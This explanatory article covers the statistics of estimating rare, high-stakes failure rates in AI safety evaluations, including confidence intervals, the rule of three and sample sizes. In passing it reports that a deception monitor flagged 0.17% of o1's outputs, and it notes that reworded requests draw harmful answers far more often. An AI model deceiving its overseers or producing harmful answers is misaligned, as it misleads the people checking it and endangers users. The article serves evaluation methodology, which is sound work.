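# Uncertainty about rare, high-stakes failures in AI evaluation

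## What does it mean to estimate a rare failure?

An AI evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside group runs on a model to find out how it behaves. Safety evaluations test for harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison or a coding assistant writing insecure code. Developers run many of these tests before release and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The result is often a rate, such as the percentage of test conversations in which the model showed the harmful behaviour.

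Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand tests, yet it may happen every day after release. How much the tests reveal about such a failure looks very different depending on whether one measures uncertainty in percentage points or as a multiple of the failure rate.

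### An evaluation as a sample

A trial is one test of a model, scored as a failure or not a failure. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial drawn from a stated distribution of inputs ends in a failure. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run n trials and use the fraction that fail as their estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes this approach to evaluations in general, treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The distribution has to be stated because a 1% failure rate over prompts that testers wrote to provoke the model means something different from a 1% failure rate over ordinary traffic.

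A second evaluation with fresh draws would give a somewhat different fraction. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average value over repeated samples. For a failure rate the formula is short. Score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The variance of one such score is p(1 − p), averaging n independent scores divides that variance by n, and the square root gives

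standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Since evaluators do not know p, they put the observed fraction in its place.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure, which produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If twenty teams ran the same evaluation on the same model, each with fresh draws, about nineteen of their intervals would contain p, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did. A procedure's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval actually contains the true value. Coverage can fall below the stated 95%. Miller's interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, often has this problem when failures are few.

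OpenAI applied a deception monitor to its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite this result in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* as typical of how developers measure rare behaviour. If the prompts were independent draws, the formulas give a standard error of about 0.013 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 0.14% to 0.20%. The roughly 170 flagged answers are enough to give a good estimate of the flagging rate.

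### Percentage points and multiples

Absolute uncertainty is uncertainty in the units of the rate itself, such as percentage points. Relative uncertainty is uncertainty as a fraction or multiple of the rate, as in "within a factor of ten". To get the relative standard error, divide the standard error by p:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small.

As p falls, the absolute standard error shrinks and the relative one grows. With 10,000 trials the figures are:

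| Failure rate p | Expected failures | Standard error, percentage points | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.03 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 316% |

The percentage-point column is misleading on its own, because the standard error shrinks as the failure becomes rarer even when it is large relative to the failure rate. In the bottom row, the standard error is only 0.003 percentage points, but that is three times the rate being estimated.

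The quantity np is the expected number of failures, so relative precision depends on how many failures the evaluators see. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, since 1/√100 is 0.1. At p = 0.00001, collecting 100 failures takes about 10 million trials. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the general rule for small p: relative accuracy δ requires about 1/(pδ²) samples. Making the failure ten times rarer therefore multiplies the required number of samples by ten, and halving the relative error multiplies it by four.

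Published sample sizes for estimating rare events differ mostly because of the precision required. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say that estimating a probability around one in 100,000 may take on the order of a million samples. That would yield about ten failures and a relative standard error near 32%, enough to get the order of magnitude right. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) calculates that estimating a probability of one in a million with 1% relative error takes 10 billion samples.

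Researchers who simulate rare events in engineering and finance usually judge their estimates by relative error. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, counts an estimate as good if it lies within a chosen fraction of the true probability. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that when the true probability is tiny, plain sampling will most likely return zero unless the sample is enormous. Judged by absolute error, that estimate can look accurate. If the true rate is 0.00001, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.001 percentage points, but its relative error is 100%, as it would be for any true rate above zero.

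Percentage points are still the right unit for many decisions. A company choosing between two assistants that fail on 2% and 9% of tasks doesn't need a relative standard error. Problems arise when people also use percentage points for rare failures.

Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and they wanted to know whether the training had made insecure comparisons rarer. Two thousand outputs per model typically contained no failures, before or after training. Both failure rates were evidently low, but the evaluators could not tell how low, or whether training had changed them, because a count of zero does not determine the rate. Telling the two rates apart by plain sampling took a few hundred thousand outputs. This implies that, in safety work generally, the better the training works, the harder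 it is to measure the failures that remain.

### What a small rate amounts to in use

If the failure probability p is one in a million and a model receives a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. If the queries fail independently, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers and treats the chance of at least one failure as roughly equal to the expected count. That approximation works only when the expected count is far below one. Here, some days have two or three failures, and about 37% of days have none.

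The same arithmetic shows how much a tenfold change in the failure rate matters. At a million queries a day, a rate of one in ten million gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure per day. A rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance, and one in a hundred thousand gives ten failures a day on average, which makes at least one nearly certain. The three rates differ by less than 0.001 percentage points, so an evaluation with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points could not distinguish them.

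Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. The current figure is probably higher, because OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Multiplying a failure rate by traffic makes sense only if the rate refers to that traffic. The mix of inputs and settings in real use is called the deployment distribution. Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand requests for help with a weapon, and such requests make up one in a hundred thousand messages. The failure rate over all traffic is one in a hundred million, or 25 failures a day at 2.5 billion daily messages. Applying the one-in-a-thousand rate to every message would wrongly give 2.5 million failures a day.

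### Rates over prompts and rates over outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour in question the elicitation probability. The overall failure rate p is the average of these probabilities over the distribution of prompts, and models with very different elicitation probabilities can have the same average.

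Two models can have the same failure rate, p = 0.00001, but fail in different ways. Model A has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing on every prompt. Model B always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never fails on the rest. An evaluator who draws a fresh prompt for every trial cannot distinguish them. If the evaluator instead has only 1,000 prompts and samples 10,000 outputs from each, there are still 10 million trials. Model A will fail about 100 times, which is enough to estimate p well. For model B, there is only about a 1% chance that the 1,000 prompts include one that causes failure. If they don't, the evaluator sees no failures. If they do, the evaluator sees about 10,000 and overestimates the rate about a hundredfold.

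Miller shows algebraically that the variance of an evaluation result is the sum of two parts, one from which questions were sampled and one from randomness in the answers. Sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the second part. All of model B's variance comes from the questions, so repeated sampling doesn't reduce it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also break evaluation results down by source of variance in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

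The difference also matters after release. Over 100,000 queries, each model has a 63% chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. The models differ in worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among those queries. It is one in 100,000 for model A, but 100% for model B whenever the queries include a bad prompt. A user who finds that prompt can make model B fail at will.

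Real models lie somewhere between the two. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without wording designed to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% produced at least one harmful answer. The 74.0% counts a request the same whether it failed once in 10,000 attempts or every time, so it is not the share of outputs that are harmful. Neither is the 1.6%, which is based only on the most predictable answer to each request.

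They also had another model reword the requests without changing the meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in a thousand with the worst of 25 rewordings. So an exact figure for one prompt is a poor guide to what happens when people ask the same thing in their own words, however many outputs the figure is based on.

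Researchers have built methods for estimating both kinds of rate. Liu and colleagues, like Reichherzer and colleagues, mainly estimate how often a given prompt leads to a failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the model deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the inputs, and estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. A figure such as "one in a million" means little unless we know which kind of rate it is.

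### Three meanings of "the tail"

Statisticians use "tail" for the part of a distribution far from its centre, where few observations fall. In writing on AI risk, the word refers to at least three things that require different mathematics.

A rare failure can mean a rare outcome, which is the sense used so far. In this sense, we use the mathematics of counting to work out how many failures to expect in n trials and which failure rates are compatible with the number seen.

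"Rare" can also describe an input or an ability level far from most of the data. An evaluator might test a model mostly on tasks of middling difficulty, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate the failure rate on much harder tasks. Failures may be very common on those tasks, but the estimate is uncertain because a fitted curve's errors typically grow with distance from most of the data.

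A rare failure can also mean an unusually severe outcome. Researchers then study the size of the harm, using tools such as extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues instead apply this theory to the largest elicitation probabilities among many queries, so readers cannot tell from the tool alone which meaning an author intends.

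A failure can belong to all three tails or only some of them. If a chatbot insults a user once in a million ordinary conversations, the failure is rare but mild. A medical assistant that gets the dose of a dangerous drug wrong in one case out of twenty fails severely, but often enough that any decent evaluation would catch it.

### Severity and the price of an error

The severity of a failure does not affect the standard error of its estimated rate. If spelling mistakes and lethal advice occur at the same rate, a hundred trials measure both rates with the same precision. Severity matters when someone acts on the estimate. Over N uses, the expected harm is N × p × s, where p is the failure rate and s is the harm from one failure, so any error in p is multiplied by N × s.

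Suppose an evaluation finds no failures, the developer assumes a rate of zero, and the true rate is 0.00001. At a million queries a day, that means an average of ten unforeseen failures a day. If each takes up five dollars of a support agent's time, the mistake costs fifty dollars a day, which is too little to matter, but if each does a million dollars of damage, the same error of 0.001 percentage points costs ten million dollars a day. For the worst failures, the relevant question is whether any will occur at all, rather than how many occur on average, because a single one can be catastrophic, as Jones and colleagues note.

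Underestimates and overestimates of a failure probability rarely do equal harm. An underestimate lets a dangerous model through, while an overestimate wastes auditing effort or delays a safe one. Parulekar and Liu therefore score estimation methods with a rule that uses the ratio between the estimate and the truth and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates. The rule also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, which the logarithmic and ratio-based rules in earlier work could not handle. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat the strongest rival on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third, but the rival could come out ahead when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

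## What can be concluded from few or no observed failures?

An evaluation with no observed failures rules out high failure rates, because a model that failed often would probably have failed at least once, but it does not show that the model never fails. The upper confidence limit is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at the stated confidence level. Statisticians have several formulas for this limit, which give nearly the same result when an evaluation produces a hundred failures but quite different results when it produces two or none.

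### The Wald interval near zero

Statisticians know Miller's interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as the Wald interval. Writing p̂ for the observed fraction of failures, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The normal-approximation 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. In that distribution, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%, and the approximation is reasonably accurate.

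With 2 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, and the 95% CLT interval runs from −0.08% to 0.48%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the condition for a negative lower bound, which for a 95% interval is that the estimate p̂ is below 1/(1 + n/3.84), where n is the number of trials. One, two or three failures meet this condition whenever n is above about 14.

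Cutting the interval off at zero would not correct its upper limit, which is also wrong and matters more for safety. If the true rate were 0.48%, a thousand trials would produce two or fewer failures about one time in seven. The upper end of a 95% interval should be the rate at which this would happen only one time in forty, which is 0.72%.

After a test with no failures, p̂ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula estimates the spread of scores from the sample, and a sample without failures has no spread. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem, since resampling a thousand zeros gives only zeros. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of zero width, and others extending below 0% or above 100%, in real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics competition.

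Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 trials on average, and many teams test it with 1,000 trials each. About 90% of the teams see no failures and compute an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate for less than 10% of the teams.

### The rule of three

A better limit for a clean result needs only the probability of getting one. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

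(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for medical readers in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read of an operation with no recorded complications, and states it for samples of more than 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.5%. At n = 1,000, both give 0.30%. For 99.9% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.001 gives about 6.9/n. The rule also shows how many trials without a failure are needed to support a safety claim. Claiming a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000.

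The limit of 0.30% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a rate of 0.2%, one in a billion, or zero. The range of compatible rates is only 0.3 percentage points wide, but rates within it can differ by any factor because the data don't rule out even the lowest ones. For a model that receives a million queries like those in the test every day, the range corresponds to between zero and 3,000 failures a day.

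Some software reports an upper limit of 0.37% for the same result of zero failures because it uses a two-sided 95% interval. That interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. A one-sided limit uses the full 5% at the upper end. Both are correct, but the one-sided limit is the natural choice for a claim that failures are rare, because the concern is that the true rate might be higher than claimed.

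The evaluator has to choose between a one-sided upper limit and a two-sided interval before seeing the data. Suppose an evaluator plans a two-sided 95% interval but switches to the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is lower than the top of the interval, whenever there are no failures. If the true failure rate is just above 0.30%, about 5% of evaluations with 1,000 trials have no failures, so the limit is below the true rate. About another 1.2% have eight or more failures, so the interval lies entirely above the true rate. Coverage is therefore just under 94% instead of 95%.

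### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. Instead of calculating one standard error from the observed fraction, it takes each candidate rate p in turn and asks whether p̂ lies within 1.96 of the standard errors which that rate would imply:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The interval contains every p that passes. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

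(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is centred on the failure rate you would get by adding about two failures and two non-failures to the data, so it has some width even when no failures are observed. In that case its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/n at 95% confidence. The interval is approximate, and for some true failure rates its coverage falls below 95%. Near zero, coverage is worst when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. A single failure then pushes the lower limit above the true rate, and coverage is only about 84%. These errors overstate the failure rate, which in safety work is usually less harmful than understating it.

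The Clopper-Pearson interval is calculated without approximation from the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of failures in n independent trials. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur with probability 2.5%. When no failures are observed, the upper limit again solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025, and the lower limit is zero. The coverage is never below 95%, but the interval is too wide on average. Because failures come in whole numbers, the error probabilities usually can't be made to equal 2.5% exactly, and the method never lets them exceed it.

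The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate p before the test, and combines it with the data to obtain a posterior, the distribution after the test. The Jeffreys prior has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a non-failure to the data. With s failures in n trials, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters s + ½ and n − s + ½. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end, except that the lower limit is usually set to zero when there are no failures. The choice of prior affects the result most when there are few failures.

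For 1,000 trials the four methods give these two-sided 95% intervals:

| Method | 2 failures | 0 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0% to 0.38% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.02% to 0.72% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Jeffreys | 0.04% to 0.64% | 0% to 0.25% |

Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's in both columns, so the complaint that Clopper-Pearson is too wide hardly applies to the upper limit here. After two failures, the extra width of Clopper-Pearson is at the lower end, where precision matters little for a safety claim. The Wald interval is the narrowest of the four after two failures because it leaves out rates that the data do not exclude. But Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, compared the expected lengths of five intervals and found that three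 of the alternatives are shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

None of the methods can estimate the failure rate precisely from two failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval is only 0.7 percentage points wide, but its upper limit is about thirty times its lower limit.

Medical statisticians reached a similar conclusion about the Wald interval. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) recommends using the exact binomial distribution when a study records few or no adverse events, because approximate methods are inaccurate with only a few events and can't be applied at all with none.

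### What the prior contributes

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the Jeffreys upper limit is 0.25%, a third lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit, but it does not come with the same guarantee. If the true failure rate is 0.26%, about 7% of 1,000-trial evaluations will have no failures, and the Jeffreys limit will be too low in all of them. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is supposed to be too low only 2.5% of the time.

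Observing no failures is evidence against high failure rates but hardly distinguishes between low ones, so the prior largely determines the lower part of the posterior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) points out that different "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting advice when no events have occurred. For example, suppose model A has no failures in 1,000 trials and model B has 5 in 10,000. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior mean failure rate is 0.100% for A and 0.060% for B, so B looks safer. With the Jeffreys prior, the means are 0.050% for A and 0.055% for B, so A looks safer.

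Other priors make a larger difference. Someone might think the failure rate is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one in a billion to 1, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. After 1,000 clean trials, this person's one-sided 95% limit is about 0.04%, a seventh of the rule-of-three limit. They also think the rate is more likely than not to be below one in a million. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, because a thousand trials can't by themselves show that the rate is so low.

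The 2002 article concludes that analysts should put what they know into the prior and report the full posterior. It also warns that an upper limit chosen to be cautious can make later calculations misleading. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 trials in each of twenty harm categories and sees no failures. Averaging the twenty upper limits gives a limit of 0.30% on the average failure rate. But the chance of seeing no failures in any category depends on the sum of the twenty rates, and calculating the 95% limit on their average directly gives 0.015%, which is twenty times lower.

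Bowyer and colleagues are more wary of informative priors, because the knowledge they require is often missing or unreliable and the choice of prior can look arbitrary. For a published safety claim, this seems the stronger consideration. A developer may have good reason to expect a new model to fail less often than its predecessor, but outsiders can't easily check that reasoning, whereas anyone can recompute a Clopper-Pearson limit from the number of failures and the number of trials. An informative prior may still be worth using for the developer's internal decisions.

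With a uniform prior, the upper limit on the failure rate exactly equals the Clopper-Pearson limit for a sample with one more trial and the same number of failures. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the uniform-prior and Clopper-Pearson limits both round to 0.37%. People often misread a confidence limit as meaning that there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below it. That reading is nearly right for someone who started with a uniform prior, but it can be far off for someone who started with a different one.

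### Simulated evaluations and the case for central-limit errors

Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on artificial evaluations, for which they knew the model's true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. They computed intervals for each dataset and counted how often these contained the true rate (their coverage). They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the coverage barely changed.

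With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less often than stated. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed near the stated coverage even in small samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. For a single model and independent questions, the researchers recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which take a few lines of code.

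These simulations provide limited evidence about rare failures. A rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is below 1% only one time in a hundred, so the reported average coverage mostly reflects models that both succeed and fail fairly often. A supplementary test used fixed success rates, but the highest was 95%, or one failure in twenty. An interval can have good average coverage over such a range and still perform badly at a failure rate of one in 10,000, because rates that low barely affect the average.

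Miller defends the central limit theorem as a general tool for evaluations. It applies to any score with finite variance when there are many questions, so he considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. The same approach covers partial credit and comparisons between two models on the same questions, and it can be corrected for questions that come in related groups. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals work only for independent trials with two outcomes.

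The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept that central-limit methods work well for evaluations with thousands of questions, and they deliberately give no exact sample size at which the methods become safe. Even in a small sample, the choice of interval method may matter little if the rate is moderate. In one of Miller's examples, a fictional model scores 83.6% on a coding test with 164 questions. The Wald interval for that score is about 78% to 89% and the Wilson interval is about 77% to 88%, a difference too small to affect any sensible decision.

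They disagree about small, specialised tests, where the simulations favour Bowyer and colleagues' position. Wilson intervals take no extra effort and do no worse in large samples, so there is no reason to prefer the Wald interval for a simple pass-or-fail evaluation. Many safety evaluations are effectively small tests even when the total number of trials is large, because developers split the trials into categories and have to assess each category from its own sample.

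Neither side's advice about sample size carries over to rare failures. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation of how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between two models. That can be far too few to put a limit on the rate of a rare failure. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, 1,000 trials produce one failure on average, and the Wald interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

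### Counting failures instead of trials

Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, study this problem directly. They ask what a plain count of failures can guarantee when the true rate may be arbitrarily small. Their starting point is a known bound on the error of the normal approximation. In the simple case where the variance is known, the coverage of a one-sided limit differs from its stated value by at most

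0.4748 / √(np(1 − p)).

For rare failures, this depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. Ten million trials are no better than a thousand if both produce five failures on average.

Evaluators don't know np, and Bai and Lam note that using the observed number of failures to show that the approximation is safe is circular. The step from 30 observed failures to an expected number near 30 relies on an approximation of the same kind. Bai and Lam instead build two new intervals from mathematical inequalities that hold for every sample size, which guarantees the coverage. They don't recommend these intervals for practical use because they are much too wide. But the intervals have explicit formulas, which make it possible to calculate how far the Wald interval is from one that is certainly valid.

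In the first of these intervals, the upper limit is the estimate multiplied by a number that depends only on s, the count of observed failures, and on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the multiplier is about 5.5 with s = 2 and about 1.3 with s = 100. The half-width of the Wald interval, as a fraction of the estimate, shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, as the relative standard error does. Bai and Lam use their second interval to show that the gap between the Wald upper limit and a valid upper limit shrinks faster, at a rate of 1/s, so the Wald upper limit becomes trustworthy as the number of failures grows. With four times as many failures, the interval is half as wide relative to the estimate, and the possible shortfall in its upper limit is about a quarter as large.

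The same dependence shows up in the Clopper-Pearson interval. As long as failures are rare, its limits as multiples of the estimate are practically the same for every n:

| Observed failures | Lower limit ÷ estimate | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

Ten failures determine the failure rate to within roughly a factor of two, whether they occur in 1,000 trials or 10 million, although the interval for 10 million trials is ten thousand times narrower in percentage points. The table has no row for zero failures because the bounds can't be expressed as multiples of an estimate of zero.

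Bai and Lam also ran simulations with a true rate of one in a million, repeating each setting 100,000 times. The coverage of the nominal 95% intervals was as follows:

| Expected failures | Trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 million | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 10 million | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 30 million | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 50 million | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
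| 100 | 100 million | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

Five million trials is a very large evaluation by any normal standard, but when the expected number of failures is five, the Wald interval still misses the true failure rate 13% of the time. Almost all of these errors make the model look safer than it is. The interval is too low if two or fewer failures occur, which happens about 12.5% of the time, and too high if twelve or more occur, which happens about 0.5% of the time.

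A common textbook rule permits the Wald interval once the expected number of failures reaches five, but the first row of the table shows that this is poor advice. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) warned in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that such rules "cannot be trusted" and that the interval's coverage behaves erratically. In the table, coverage falls slightly as the expected number of failures rises from 50 to 100. This happens because the observed number of failures is always a whole number. As the expected number changes, individual counts switch between giving an interval that contains the true rate and giving one that doesn't, and coverage jumps at each switch.

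Bai and Lam recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval when the stated confidence has to be guaranteed and the Wilson interval otherwise. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper-Pearson because it is narrower for the coverage it delivers. That preference is reasonable for comparing ordinary benchmark scores. But a claim that a dangerous failure is rare depends only on the upper limit, and when the observed failure rate is near zero, Clopper-Pearson guarantees its coverage with almost no loosening of that limit.

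An evaluator can also fix the number of failures in advance instead of the number of trials, and test until that many have occurred. The Wald interval does much better under this design. In Bai and Lam's simulations, its coverage was 95.7% when testing stopped at the fifth failure and 95.1% when it stopped at the thirtieth, because the design rules out samples with no failures or very few, which make the interval unreliable when the number of trials is fixed. The Wilson interval did worse, with 92.5% coverage at five failures, and the exact interval for this design had coverage very close to 95%. The evaluator also knows the relative precision before testing begins, because it depends on the number of failures, but can't know how many trials will be needed. Thirty failures at a rate of one in a million take 30 million trials on average, and testing would continue indefinitely if the model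 never failed.

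## How many tests would show that a failure is rare enough?

A developer who wants to claim that a failure is rarer than some rate p can work out in advance how many clean trials the claim takes. Solving the equation behind the rule of three, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for n instead of p gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

99% confidence requires about 4.6/p trials. The last column of the table shows the cost of testing to 95% confidence at one cent per trial.

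| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Cost of the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | $3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | $300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | $300,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | $3 million |
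| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | $30 million |

A short question and answer might cost one cent. If each trial instead has an AI agent work for an hour at a cost of ten dollars, $30 million buys only enough trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

A model can fail at least once in this many trials even if its true failure rate is below the claimed rate. If the two rates are equal, the model has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. That chance rises to 22% if the true rate is half the claimed rate, and to 74% if it is a tenth. For a 95% chance, the true rate must be about one-sixtieth of the claimed rate.

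The developer can instead plan a test that allows one failure. For a claim of one in 1,000, this takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. The developer has to choose this plan before seeing any results. A policy of running 2,995 trials and extending the test to 4,740 if there is one failure gives a model with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

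Reliability engineers faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as flight controls, whose probability of failure typically had to be between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. If the probability is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

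Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict from the record of past bug fixes how often a program will fail after the next fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. They extended this trend to the reliability that flight control requires and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, even if the trend held perfectly.

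Testing faster than real time is more promising, but only for systems that receive inputs slowly in use. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second, they can expect to reach the one-in-a-billion level in 1.3 years. This did not help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second in use. It suits chatbots better, because evaluators can run thousands of copies at once and state the required failure rate per conversation. But as Butler and Finelli note, testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

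Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. By their analysis, an observer with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving the program even odds of lasting another billion.

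They didn't regard such requirements as absurd. Even at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one over 30 years. Their advice was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on software this reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, there is a similar tension in the international safety standard IEC 61508, which highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

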